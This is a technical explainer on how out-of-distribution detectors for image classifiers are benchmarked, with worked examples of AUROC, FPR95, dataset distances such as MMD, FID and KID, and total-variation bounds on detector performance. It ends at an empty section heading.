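# Measuring how far out-of-distribution test sets lie from the training data, and what this means for comparing detectors

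## How out-of-distribution detectors are tested

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of those ten labels to any input, even a handwritten digit, and often with high confidence. A detector scores each input by how different it looks from the training data, so that a system can reject the most unusual inputs or pass them to a person. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and data from another source, which the detector should flag, are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

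Researchers test detectors on pairs of datasets, each made up of one ID test set and one OOD test set. The results depend heavily on the pair, so a detector that performs excellently on one may be mediocre on another. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how different the two sets in a pair are, and to work out what that difference predicts about a detector's results.

### From two lists of scores to one number

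Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave the test its present form in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which proposed standard tasks and metrics. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) use a recent version in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a public benchmark with code for about 40 methods. They train a classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The ID test set is 9,000 other CIFAR-10 images that the classifier has not seen. For the OOD test set, they take another public dataset and remove any images that belong to CIFAR-10 classes. They then run the detector on each image separately, which gives them a list of scores for each test set.

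In use, a detector also needs a threshold, and it flags any input whose score reaches that threshold and accepts the rest. A test instead measures how well the scores of ID inputs separate from those of OOD inputs. Suppose a detector gives five ID images the scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five OOD images the scores 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, where a higher score means the image looks less like the training data.

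The most common summary is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots correct alarms against false alarms at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more foreign than a random ID input. The toy lists give 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The OOD image with score 4 ranks above three ID images, those with scores 6 and 7 rank above four each, and those with scores 9 and 10 rank above all five. The OOD image therefore ranks higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

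FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95%) instead uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be just above 8. The detector then also accepts the OOD images with scores 4, 6 and 7, and FPR95 is 3/5, or 0.60.

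AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. Lowering the one unusually high ID score from 8 to 5.5 raises AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 but cuts FPR95 from 0.60 to 0.20. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the most unusual scores.

The name FPR95 is used for two different measures. The definition here treats ID inputs as the "positive" class, as the first version of OpenOOD did. OpenOOD version 1.5 treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the toy lists, that gives 0.40 instead of 0.60. The AUROC is the same either way, which is one good reason to prefer it when comparing papers. However, Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out that AUROC doesn't account for how rare one kind of input is, so it is poorly suited to cases with very unequal numbers of ID and OOD inputs.

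### Two simple detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel's own detector needs nothing but the classifier's output. For each input, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw numbers called logits, $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j}}$$

The detector scores each input by its maximum softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution. With three classes, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a maximum of 0.94, which suggests the input is in-distribution, while logits of 1, 1 and 0 give 0.42, which suggests it may not be.

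A single probability from a classifier is a poor guide to confidence, but a detector only has to rank inputs, and badly calibrated probabilities can still rank them well. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. Real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, and the AUROC for digits against noise was 0.90.

The other simple detector measures an input's distance from the training data. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the vector of numbers in its next-to-last layer describes the image compactly. These vectors make up the network's feature space. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the vector of every training image, scaled to length 1. They score a new input by the distance from its vector to the $k$-th closest stored vector, with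 $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. They set the threshold from ID data alone, so the detector needs no out-of-distribution examples. The older Mahalanobis detector replaces the stored vectors with a bell-shaped distribution for each class and measures the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for the spread of the data.

Sun and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Averaged over five OOD sets, the nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR95 of 29%, against 58% for maximum softmax probability. The nearest-neighbour detector's rate varied widely between sets, with 28% of photographed house numbers and 48% of photographs of places wrongly accepted as in-distribution.

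### The score of an input and the distance between datasets

The word "distance" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. The nearest-neighbour detector computes the distance from a single input to the training data, whereas a dataset distance is one number for how different two whole datasets are.

In the toy lists, the average score is 3.8 for the ID images and 7.2 for the OOD images, and the gap of 3.4 is a crude dataset distance. Yet the OOD image with score 4 looks less foreign than the ID image with score 8. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes a real case in which a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, separated the digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.97. Some of the clothing still got very low uncertainty, and some malformed digits got high uncertainty.

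A deployed detector has to evaluate each input as it arrives, without a sample of OOD data for comparison. A dataset distance requires such a sample, so it is mainly useful for designing or interpreting tests.

### Kinds of difference, and near and far

Semantic shift between two image collections is a change in what the images depict, such as when the test set includes bicycles, a class absent from the training set. Covariate shift is a change in appearance or style while the classes stay the same, such as when the test set shows familiar objects at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes.

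In practice the axes are hard to separate. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that a shift in the distribution of classes, $P(Y)$, also shifts the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, because new classes come with new pixels. But $P(X)$ can shift without a shift in $P(Y)$, as when photographs of dogs are blurred.

Most work on OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift, but detectors may respond to other differences between the datasets. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reported that the leading detectors of the time relied heavily on covariate shift, so they did well when the OOD images also looked different and much worse when the images looked similar. A detector can therefore get a high AUROC without detecting semantic shift, for example by telling crisp photographs from blurred ones.

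Benchmarks sort OOD sets into near-OOD sets, which are similar to the ID data and supposedly hard to detect, and far-OOD sets, which are dissimilar and supposedly easy to detect. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD sets as those with only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as those that also have obvious covariate shift. In version 1.5, the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of thumbnail photographs in 100 other classes, and Tiny ImageNet, another set of object photographs. The far-OOD sets are MNIST digits, house numbers, close-ups of textures and photographs of places. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from one larger collection, so the pair is about as clean a case of semantic shift as the standard datasets offer.

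These judgements are sensible but subjective. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found the meaning of the labels too ambiguous to sort the OOD sets by, so they grouped the sets by how well detectors had done on them. This is a fair way to build an easy group and a hard group, but it can't explain why one group is easier, because the sets were grouped by how easy they were.

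The near and far labels also change between papers. The 2022 version of OpenOOD excluded iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, from its far group for ImageNet, but the 2024 version included it. For MNIST, the 2022 version lists pictures of clothing as near. Valdenegro-Toro draws on that paper but lists them as far. Some later researchers group datasets by a measured distance instead.

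### The same images, two very different results

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper text, then tested whether its output could be used to detect text from other sources. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for weblogs, which they attributed to weblogs being closer in style to newspapers. By this explanation, the score would fall as the OOD data get closer to the training data. A recent table of results shows that this explanation is incomplete.

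In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) tried to make detector tests less sensitive to how researchers split the data. As a reference point, they ran eight detectors on each of eleven dataset pairs 100 times, each with a different random split, and averaged the results. Their classifier was a vision transformer, a common type of image network, trained first on ImageNet and then on the in-distribution (ID) dataset.

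One of the eight is the energy detector of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It works from the same logits as maximum softmax probability but computes

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)}$$

and treats a higher energy as more foreign. The difference lies in what softmax throws away. Add 5 to every logit and the softmax probabilities do not change at all, while the energy falls by 5. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photographed house number had nearly identical top probabilities, 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

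The table below shows the energy detector's AUROC on six of the pairs. In the first column of results, the classifier was trained on ID data only. In the second, it was trained for five more rounds with OOD images from the same dataset as the OOD test images but from different classes. This extra training is called outlier exposure.

| ID data | OOD data | Group | AUROC, ID training only | AUROC, with outlier exposure |
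|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | far | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | far | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | near | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | far | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | far | 0.66 | 0.97 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the results roughly match the labels. After outlier exposure, the detector scores 0.92 against CIFAR-100 and almost exactly 1.00 against MNIST. The MNIST score is that high largely because the detector was trained on other digits. Without that training, it is 0.95, only slightly above the score for CIFAR-100.

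With the roles swapped, so that CIFAR-100 is the ID data and CIFAR-10 is the OOD data, the AUROC falls to 0.74 with outlier exposure and 0.70 without. The gap in FPR95 is larger. Without outlier exposure, the detector wrongly accepts about 31% of OOD images when CIFAR-10 is the ID data and about 85% when CIFAR-100 is. Many natural measures of the difference between two datasets give the same number whichever comes first, so no such measure can predict both AUROCs, 0.93 and 0.70, on its own.

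The classifier is probably part of the explanation. Telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling ten apart, and the standard classifiers in OpenOOD v1.5 get 95% of CIFAR-10 test images right but only 77% of CIFAR-100 ones. A classifier that is less certain about ID images gives many of them scores similar to those of OOD images, which makes the two harder to separate. If that is right, AUROC can be low because the ID images are hard to classify, even when the OOD data isn't especially close to them.

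Datasets labelled far are not always easier to detect than those labelled near. With a CIFAR-100 classifier trained without outlier exposure, the energy detector scored 0.66 on handwritten digits, which look nothing like colour photographs, and 0.70 on CIFAR-10. Scores also vary within the far group, where the same detector reached 0.91 on textures. Five of the eight detectors that Urrea-Castaño and colleagues ran did worse on digits than on CIFAR-10. OpenOOD v1.5, which used a different network, also found a reversal with CIFAR-100 as ID data. Both maximum softmax probability and energy averaged slightly lower on the far group than on the near one.

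This matters because papers test on different dataset pairs. Zhang and colleagues charted the test sets used in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern. Some of the datasets also contain errors. A reader who finds an AUROC of 0.95 in one paper and 0.74 in another, on different pairs, therefore cannot tell whether the first detector is better or had an easier test.

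## Distances computed from two samples of data

A dataset distance needs no detector, so researchers can compute it before they run a test. Most of the distances in use were developed to test statistical hypotheses or to check how close generated pictures are to real ones. The procedure is much the same for all of them:

1. Choose a representation. This can be the raw pixels, but it is usually the feature space of a neural network, called the encoder.
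2. Draw a sample of the same size from each dataset.
3. Apply the distance formula to the two samples.
4. Apply the same formula to two ID samples of that size, for example two halves of the ID data. The result is a reference distance.

Without the fourth step, the distance is hard to interpret, because these distances have no natural unit and some stay well above zero even when both samples come from the same source. If the encoder is the classifier under test, neither ID sample should include images used in its training, because a network may represent memorised images differently from new ones.

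Pixel distances are a poor choice for photographs, because moving a picture of a dog slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel value even though the dog stays the same. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, a paper on image generators, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) consider pixel distances to be of little value for complex natural images.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as a way to decide whether two samples come from the same source. OOD researchers took it up early, and the paper on the detector ODIN already used it to compare test sets. The name describes the idea. Take a collection $\mathcal{F}$ of smooth functions, average each function over the ID data and over the OOD data, and find the function whose two averages differ most:

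$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big( \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}[f(y)] \big)$$

Here $x$ is a random ID input and $y$ a random OOD input. Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. A kernel $k(x, y)$ is a formula for the similarity of two inputs, and each kernel comes with its own collection of functions, for which the answer reduces to average similarities. From $m$ ID points and $n$ OOD points, the standard unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

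$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

In words, it is the average similarity within the ID sample, plus the average similarity within the OOD sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two samples. The first two averages exclude each point's similarity to itself.

The usual choice of kernel is the Gaussian,

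$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, explain why the width can't be extreme. If it is close to zero, every point is similar only to itself, and if it is enormous, every pair has similarity 1. In both cases the similarities carry no information about the data.

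The median rule is the common way to choose an intermediate value of $\sigma$. It sets $\sigma = \sqrt{H/2}$, where $H$ is the median squared distance over all pairs of points in the two samples pooled together.

Suppose the ID points are 0, 1 and 2 and the OOD points are 3, 4 and 5. The six points form 15 pairs, whose median distance is 2, so $H = 4$ and the kernel becomes $\exp(-d^2/4)$ for two points a distance $d$ apart. The similarity is 0.779 at distance 1, 0.368 at distance 2, 0.105 at distance 3, 0.018 at distance 4 and 0.002 at distance 5.

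- The three ID pairs have distances 1, 1 and 2, so their average similarity is (0.779 + 0.779 + 0.368)/3 = 0.642. The OOD pairs have the same distances and the same average.
- The nine pairs that join an ID point to an OOD point have one distance of 1, two of 2, three of 3, two of 4 and one of 5. Their average similarity is 0.208.
- The squared MMD is 0.642 + 0.642 − 2 × 0.208 = 0.868.

For the reference distance, suppose a second ID sample also contains 0, 1 and 2. With the same kernel, the estimated squared distance is −0.24. Gretton and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate has to be able to take negative values. When the true value is zero, some estimates must fall below zero for the average to be zero.

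The result depends on the width. At a width of 0.1 or 100, the six points give a squared MMD below 0.001. Some researchers use another version of the median rule, $\sigma = \sqrt{H}$, which gives 0.83 here instead of 0.87. Papers also differ in whether they divide the squared distance by $\sigma^2$ or $2\sigma^2$. Other researchers can therefore use a reported MMD only if the paper states the exact kernel.

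A Gaussian MMD can separate near datasets from far ones, but it is close to useless for separating far from farther. Moving the OOD points to 10, 11 and 12 and recomputing the median raises the squared MMD to 1.36. With the points at 100, 101 and 102, it falls to 1.28, although the gap is ten times as large, because the median rule widens the kernel to match. Keeping the original width doesn't help, since the similarity between the two sets is then practically zero in both cases and the squared MMD is 1.28 each time.

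*M3-Score* (2026), a method for evaluating generated radiology images, depends less on a single kernel width because it averages kernels of several widths set from the median. It also scales all feature vectors to length 1, which limits how far apart two images can be.

Gretton and colleagues show that the Gaussian MMD between two complete distributions is zero only if they are identical, so in principle it can detect any difference. It can also work with little data. In one of their experiments, an MMD test compared 25 samples of tumour tissue with 25 of normal tissue, each with 12,600 measurements, and detected the difference in 99% of repetitions.

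*Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes a test that compares the MMD between two samples with a threshold. If both samples came from the same source, the MMD would exceed this threshold at most, say, 5% of the time. An MMD above the threshold is evidence that the sources differ, but not that the difference is large, because with enough images even a trivial difference in compression will push the MMD above it.

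### Kernel inception distance

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed a version of MMD with no width to tune. The kernel inception distance (KID) is the squared MMD between feature vectors from Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet that describes each image by $d = 2048$ numbers. Its kernel is a cubic polynomial:

$$k(x, y) = \left(\frac{x^\top y}{d} + 1\right)^3$$

With a single feature, this expands to $1 + 3xy + 3x^2y^2 + x^3y^3$, and the squared MMD becomes

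$$3(\Delta_1)^2 + 3(\Delta_2)^2 + (\Delta_3)^2$$

where $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the differences between the two datasets in the average of $x$, of $x^2$ and of $x^3$. KID therefore compares the centre, spread and lopsidedness of the features. Two datasets that agree on all three have a KID of zero, whatever else differs.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging over several small samples. In their experiments, they drew 1,000 images at a time and repeated this 100 times.

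### Fréchet and Wasserstein distances

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the standard measure for generated images. It uses the same Inception features but summarises each dataset by a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared Fréchet distance between datasets 1 and 2 is

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

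where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With one feature, it is simply the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The points 0, 1, 2 and 3, 4, 5 have means of 1 and 4 and equal spreads, so the squared distance is 9. FID normally leaves the distance squared, though some papers take the root.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that points must travel to turn one sample into the other. For two samples of $n$ points,

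$$W_1 = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \lVert x_i - y_{\pi(i)} \rVert$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the points off. In one dimension, the best pairing matches the smallest with the smallest and so on upwards, so 0, 1 and 2 each travel 3 units and the distance is 3. For OOD points at 10, 11 and 12 it is 10, and for 100, 101 and 102 it is 100. Unlike the Gaussian MMD, it has no ceiling.

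These distances are closely related. The Fréchet distance is a Wasserstein distance, with squared travel distances, between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions fitted to the data. The MMD recipe also gives the Wasserstein distance if it uses all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If it uses all functions between −1 and 1, it gives twice the total variation distance, which determines how well the best possible detector can do.

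The Wasserstein distance would be the natural choice, but it is difficult to estimate accurately in high dimensions. *Bi-fidelity Variational Auto-encoder for Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) notes this difficulty and uses KID instead. With thousands of features, even two samples from the same source contain few points that lie close together. Matching the points in one sample to those in the other therefore gives a distance well above zero, although the true distance is zero.

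### Same mean, same variance, different data

A small example shows how the formulas differ. Half of the ID values are −1 and half are 1. Three quarters of the OOD values are 0, one eighth are −2 and one eighth are 2. No value appears in both datasets, so a detector could separate them perfectly.

Both datasets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. The averages of their cubes are also equal, so KID, which uses a cubic kernel, is zero as well. The squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 is 0.15, and the Wasserstein distance is 1 because every point has to move by one unit.

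How much this matters for real features is an empirical question, but Bińkowski and colleagues give some reason for suspicion. They observe that Inception features are never negative and that about 2% are typically exactly zero, so no normal distribution can describe them exactly. A Fréchet distance near zero is therefore weak evidence that two datasets are alike, though a value well above its reference is good evidence that they differ.

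### The encoder decides what counts as different

No formula can recover a difference that the encoder has discarded. The encoder can also exaggerate differences that a person would consider minor.

*More Than Meets the Eye* (Calderon-Ramirez and Oala, 2021) measured how far MNIST's handwritten digits are from photographed house numbers and from Tiny ImageNet's photographs of objects, using the features of a network trained on ImageNet. All four of its measures placed MNIST nearer to the object photographs, even though the house numbers are also digits. On one measure, the distance was 15 to the object photographs and 42 to the house numbers.

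In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) scored each medical scan by how far its feature vector lay from the average ID vector. They did this in three feature spaces: one from a network trained on ImageNet, one from a network trained on radiology images, and one consisting of 464 radiomic features, which are standard hand-designed statistics of brightness and texture.

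For breast scans from two makes of scanner, the AUROC was 0.43 with ImageNet features, 0.35 with radiology features and 1.00 with radiomic features. For two types of brain scan, ImageNet features scored highest at 0.91, followed by radiomic features at 0.76 and radiology features at 0.64. The scoring rule was the same throughout, so the differences within each comparison come only from the features. Radiology features scored lowest both times, so training an encoder on radiology images doesn't guarantee better results on medical scans.

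### Sample size

Bińkowski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's training images with its test images, which gives an ID-to-ID reference distance. Both sets come from the same source, so the true distance should be about zero. KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, but FID was about 8.1 even with all 10,000 test images, and was still falling as the sample grew.

Estimates of the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) are biased upwards because FID can't be negative, so errors in the estimated means and covariances increase it instead of cancelling out. The bias shrinks as the sample grows. Two FIDs are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same number of images, and even that isn't always enough, because the bias can differ between dataset pairs. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which estimates from 50,000 samples reliably put two distances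 in the wrong order. Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the error, because the estimates vary very little around the wrong value.

This is a practical problem for OOD tests because FID needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 images to be stable, according to figures that Konz and colleagues cite, and many OOD sets are smaller. The reference distance in step 4 shows how large the bias is for the ID data at the sample size in use, but it can't fully correct the bias for a different OOD set.

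### Fréchet Radiomic Distance

Konz and colleagues designed the Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD) to help decide whether a model trained on one hospital's scans will work on another's. FRD computes the 464 radiomic features for each scan, rescales each feature by its mean and spread in the reference dataset, and takes the logarithm of the Fréchet distance. It changes little even when the sample shrinks to 10 images. Konz and colleagues think this is because a few features dominate the distance, so it behaves as if it had far fewer dimensions.

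They consider raw FIDs hard to interpret across datasets because the value depends on the particular dataset and on the sample size. They therefore also propose a normalised measure. Score every scan by its distance from the average ID feature vector, as in the comparison of feature spaces above, and compute the AUROC for new scans against ID scans. The measure stretches that AUROC so that 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation:

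$$\text{nFRD}_{\text{group}} = 2(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

The table gives their results for new sets of 100 scans, averaged over ten random draws. The "same source" columns are ID-to-ID reference values.

| ID data | OOD data | FID, same source | FID, OOD | Normalised, same source | Normalised, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, GE scanner | Siemens scanner | 92 | 178 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Brain MRI, T2 type | T1 type | 73 | 223 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
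| Lumbar spine, CT | MRI | 77 | 277 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Abdomen, MRI | CT | 48 | 338 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Scans from the same source have FIDs between 48 and 92, so a reader could not tell from an FID of 90 alone whether the data had changed.

The normalised measure is better at detecting that scans differ, but worse at grading how much. Konz and colleagues rank the four datasets by how different the scans look, and raw FID gives the same order. The normalised measure gives 1.00 to both the least and the most different datasets.

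The measure also fits poorly with how much the models' performance dropped. For the breast scans, the Dice score for outlining the breast (where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.88 to 0.75. For the brain scans, the score for outlining tumours fell from 0.44 to 0.005, yet that pair has the lowest normalised value, 0.62. Using the measure to predict the AUROC of other detectors would also be partly circular, because the measure is itself the AUROC of a simple detector.

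Konz and colleagues tested more directly whether distances track the fall in performance. They took models trained on one type of brain or abdominal scan, tested them on several OOD types, and checked whether the models performed worse on the more distant of two OOD sets. They made ten such comparisons across several tasks. In a separate experiment, they used six image-translation models to make scans of one type look like another, then calculated the correlation between each distance and task performance on the converted scans. If a distance tracks performance, this correlation should be negative.

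| Distance | Features | OOD sets ranked correctly | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRD | radiomic | 8 of 10 | −0.43 |
| RadFID (Fréchet) | radiology network | 8 of 10 | −0.36 |
| FID | ImageNet network | 6 of 10 | −0.17 |
| CMMD (MMD) | CLIP, an image-and-text network | 6 of 10 | −0.08 |
| KID | ImageNet network | 5 of 10, with 4 ties | −0.17 |

Konz and colleagues conclude that FRD outperforms the other distances at ranking OOD sets, but by this count it only ties with RadFID. Eight is also the highest score that any single distance could have reached, because the tasks do not all rank the datasets in the same order. Performance on one type of abdominal scan was far worse than on another for outlining the liver (0.26 against 0.78) but marginally better for detecting whether the liver was present (0.87 against 0.85). Any distance has to put one type further away,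 so it must rank them wrongly for one of the tasks. FRD's ranking matched the marginal difference, and RadFID's matched the large one.

The ten comparisons involve only four pairs of OOD sets, which also weakens the evidence. The correlations are modest, and each is based on six translation models. RadFID did better than FRD on outlining tasks when the abdominal scans were excluded, with a correlation of −0.70 against −0.58. The results do support the claim that features suited to medical images track performance better than features learned from everyday photographs.

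The choice of distance formula also mattered. When Konz and colleagues kept the radiomic features but replaced the Fréchet distance with a Gaussian MMD, the correlation was near zero or had the wrong sign for all but one task. They suspect that the kernel needed tuning.

### Deep dataset dissimilarity measures

Calderon-Ramirez, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2020), in *MixMOOD*, had a different practical question. In semi-supervised learning, a classifier learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled images often come from another source, and it would be useful to know beforehand which collection will help most. Their deep dataset dissimilarity measures are an attempt to find out cheaply:

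1. Draw 80 images at random from the labelled set and 80 from the unlabelled set.
2. Run them through a network already trained on ImageNet, which gives 512 features per image.
3. Compute the dissimilarity between the two samples.
4. Do the same within the labelled set, to get a reference value.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two values, and average it over 30 repetitions.

The third step has four versions. Two find each labelled image's nearest neighbour in the other sample, using Euclidean or Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences along each feature). The other two build a histogram of each feature for both samples, compare the histograms using Jensen–Shannon divergence or cosine distance, and add up the results for all 512 features. The histogram versions treat the features as independent, so they miss changes in how features vary together, which the Fréchet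 distance includes.

Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues say that these distances are not true metrics. The distance from a dataset to itself isn't exactly zero, partly because the last step takes an absolute value, which makes random variation in either direction positive. Swapping the two datasets can also change the result. This asymmetry may be an advantage for OOD detection, since detectors' results also change when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 swap roles.

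To test the measures, they trained classifiers on five classes of MNIST, CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) with the semi-supervised algorithm MixMatch. Either half or all of the 3,000 unlabelled images came from another source. The five sources were the dataset's other five classes, two other image collections and two kinds of pure noise, giving ten conditions for each dataset.

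The cosine version did best overall. With 60 labelled images, its correlation with accuracy was −0.94 for MNIST, −0.92 for CIFAR-10 and −0.79 for FashionMNIST. The corresponding correlations for the Euclidean version were −0.90, −0.85 and only −0.27.

These correlations are impressive, but the noise accounts for some of them. Random dots are obviously poor training data for recognising animals, so no distance measure is needed to identify them. Without the four noise conditions, the cosine version's correlation, recalculated from the published averages, is −0.96 for MNIST and −0.82 for FashionMNIST. For CIFAR-10 it is +0.37, which is the wrong sign.

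In a shorter version of the work, Calderon-Ramirez and Oala report that the cosine measure's top two sources included the one with the best accuracy in seven of nine cases. Picking two of the three real-image sources at random would have done so in about five, so the measure's success is modest.

The CIFAR-10 failure is the most relevant to OOD detection. Its real-image sources all had cosine distances between 0.4 and 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4, while unlabelled sets of pure noise scored around 9. The measure easily separated photographs from noise, but it could not reliably rank sets of photographs, which are what near-OOD tests use.

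## What a distance implies about the best possible detector

Total variation distance in principle sets a ceiling on any detector's AUROC, though for most pairs of image datasets the ceiling is too high to matter. The Fréchet distance and MMD also describe how two datasets differ, but neither translates directly into a limit on AUROC.

### Total variation distance and the overlap index

The total variation distance (TV) between an ID distribution $P$ and an OOD distribution $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on detectors of machine-written text, gives the standard definition:

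$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx$$

An event $A$ is any set of possible inputs, and $p$ and $q$ are the two densities. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input.

Suppose there are only four kinds of image. They make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the ID data, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the OOD data. An image has probability 0.3 of being the third or fourth kind in the ID data, and 0.7 in the OOD data. No other group of kinds gives a larger difference, so TV is 0.4.

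*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) defines the overlap index as the area that the two densities share, $\int \min(p(x), q(x))\,dx$, which equals 1 − TV. In the example, it is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6.

### The ceiling on AUROC

At any given threshold, a detector flags some set of inputs, and that set is an event. Its true positive rate is the probability of the event in the OOD data, and its false positive rate is the probability of the same event in the ID data. (FPR95, as defined earlier, uses the opposite convention.) The two rates therefore can't differ by more than TV:

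$$\text{TPR} \le \min(\text{FPR} + \text{TV},\ 1)$$

This holds at every threshold, so it limits the whole curve whose area is the AUROC. The curve fits inside a square with sides of length 1, and the rule excludes a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1 - \text{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

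*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) credits this upper bound to Sadasivan and colleagues, who argued from it that machine-written text would become impossible to detect as it came to resemble human writing.

The best possible detector ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which is how many times more common an input is in the OOD data than in the ID data. If it flags every input with a ratio above 1, the share of OOD inputs flagged exceeds the share of ID inputs flagged by exactly TV. Chakraborty and colleagues state that this detector attains the ceiling, which is true at that threshold but not generally true of the AUROC, because the AUROC depends on all the thresholds. In the example with four kinds of image, the ceiling is 0.82 but this detector's AUROC is 0.75.

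The best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling only if the two densities are equal wherever they overlap. For instance, if ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and OOD inputs evenly from 0.2 to 1.2, TV is 0.2 and the best AUROC is 0.68, which equals the ceiling. For other densities with the same TV, the best detector's AUROC can be as low as (1 + TV)/2. This is the area under two straight lines that run from the corners of the plot to the point where the ROC curve must touch the limit.

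| TV | Lowest possible AUROC of the best detector | Ceiling on AUROC | Lowest possible FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

### Why the ceiling seldom binds

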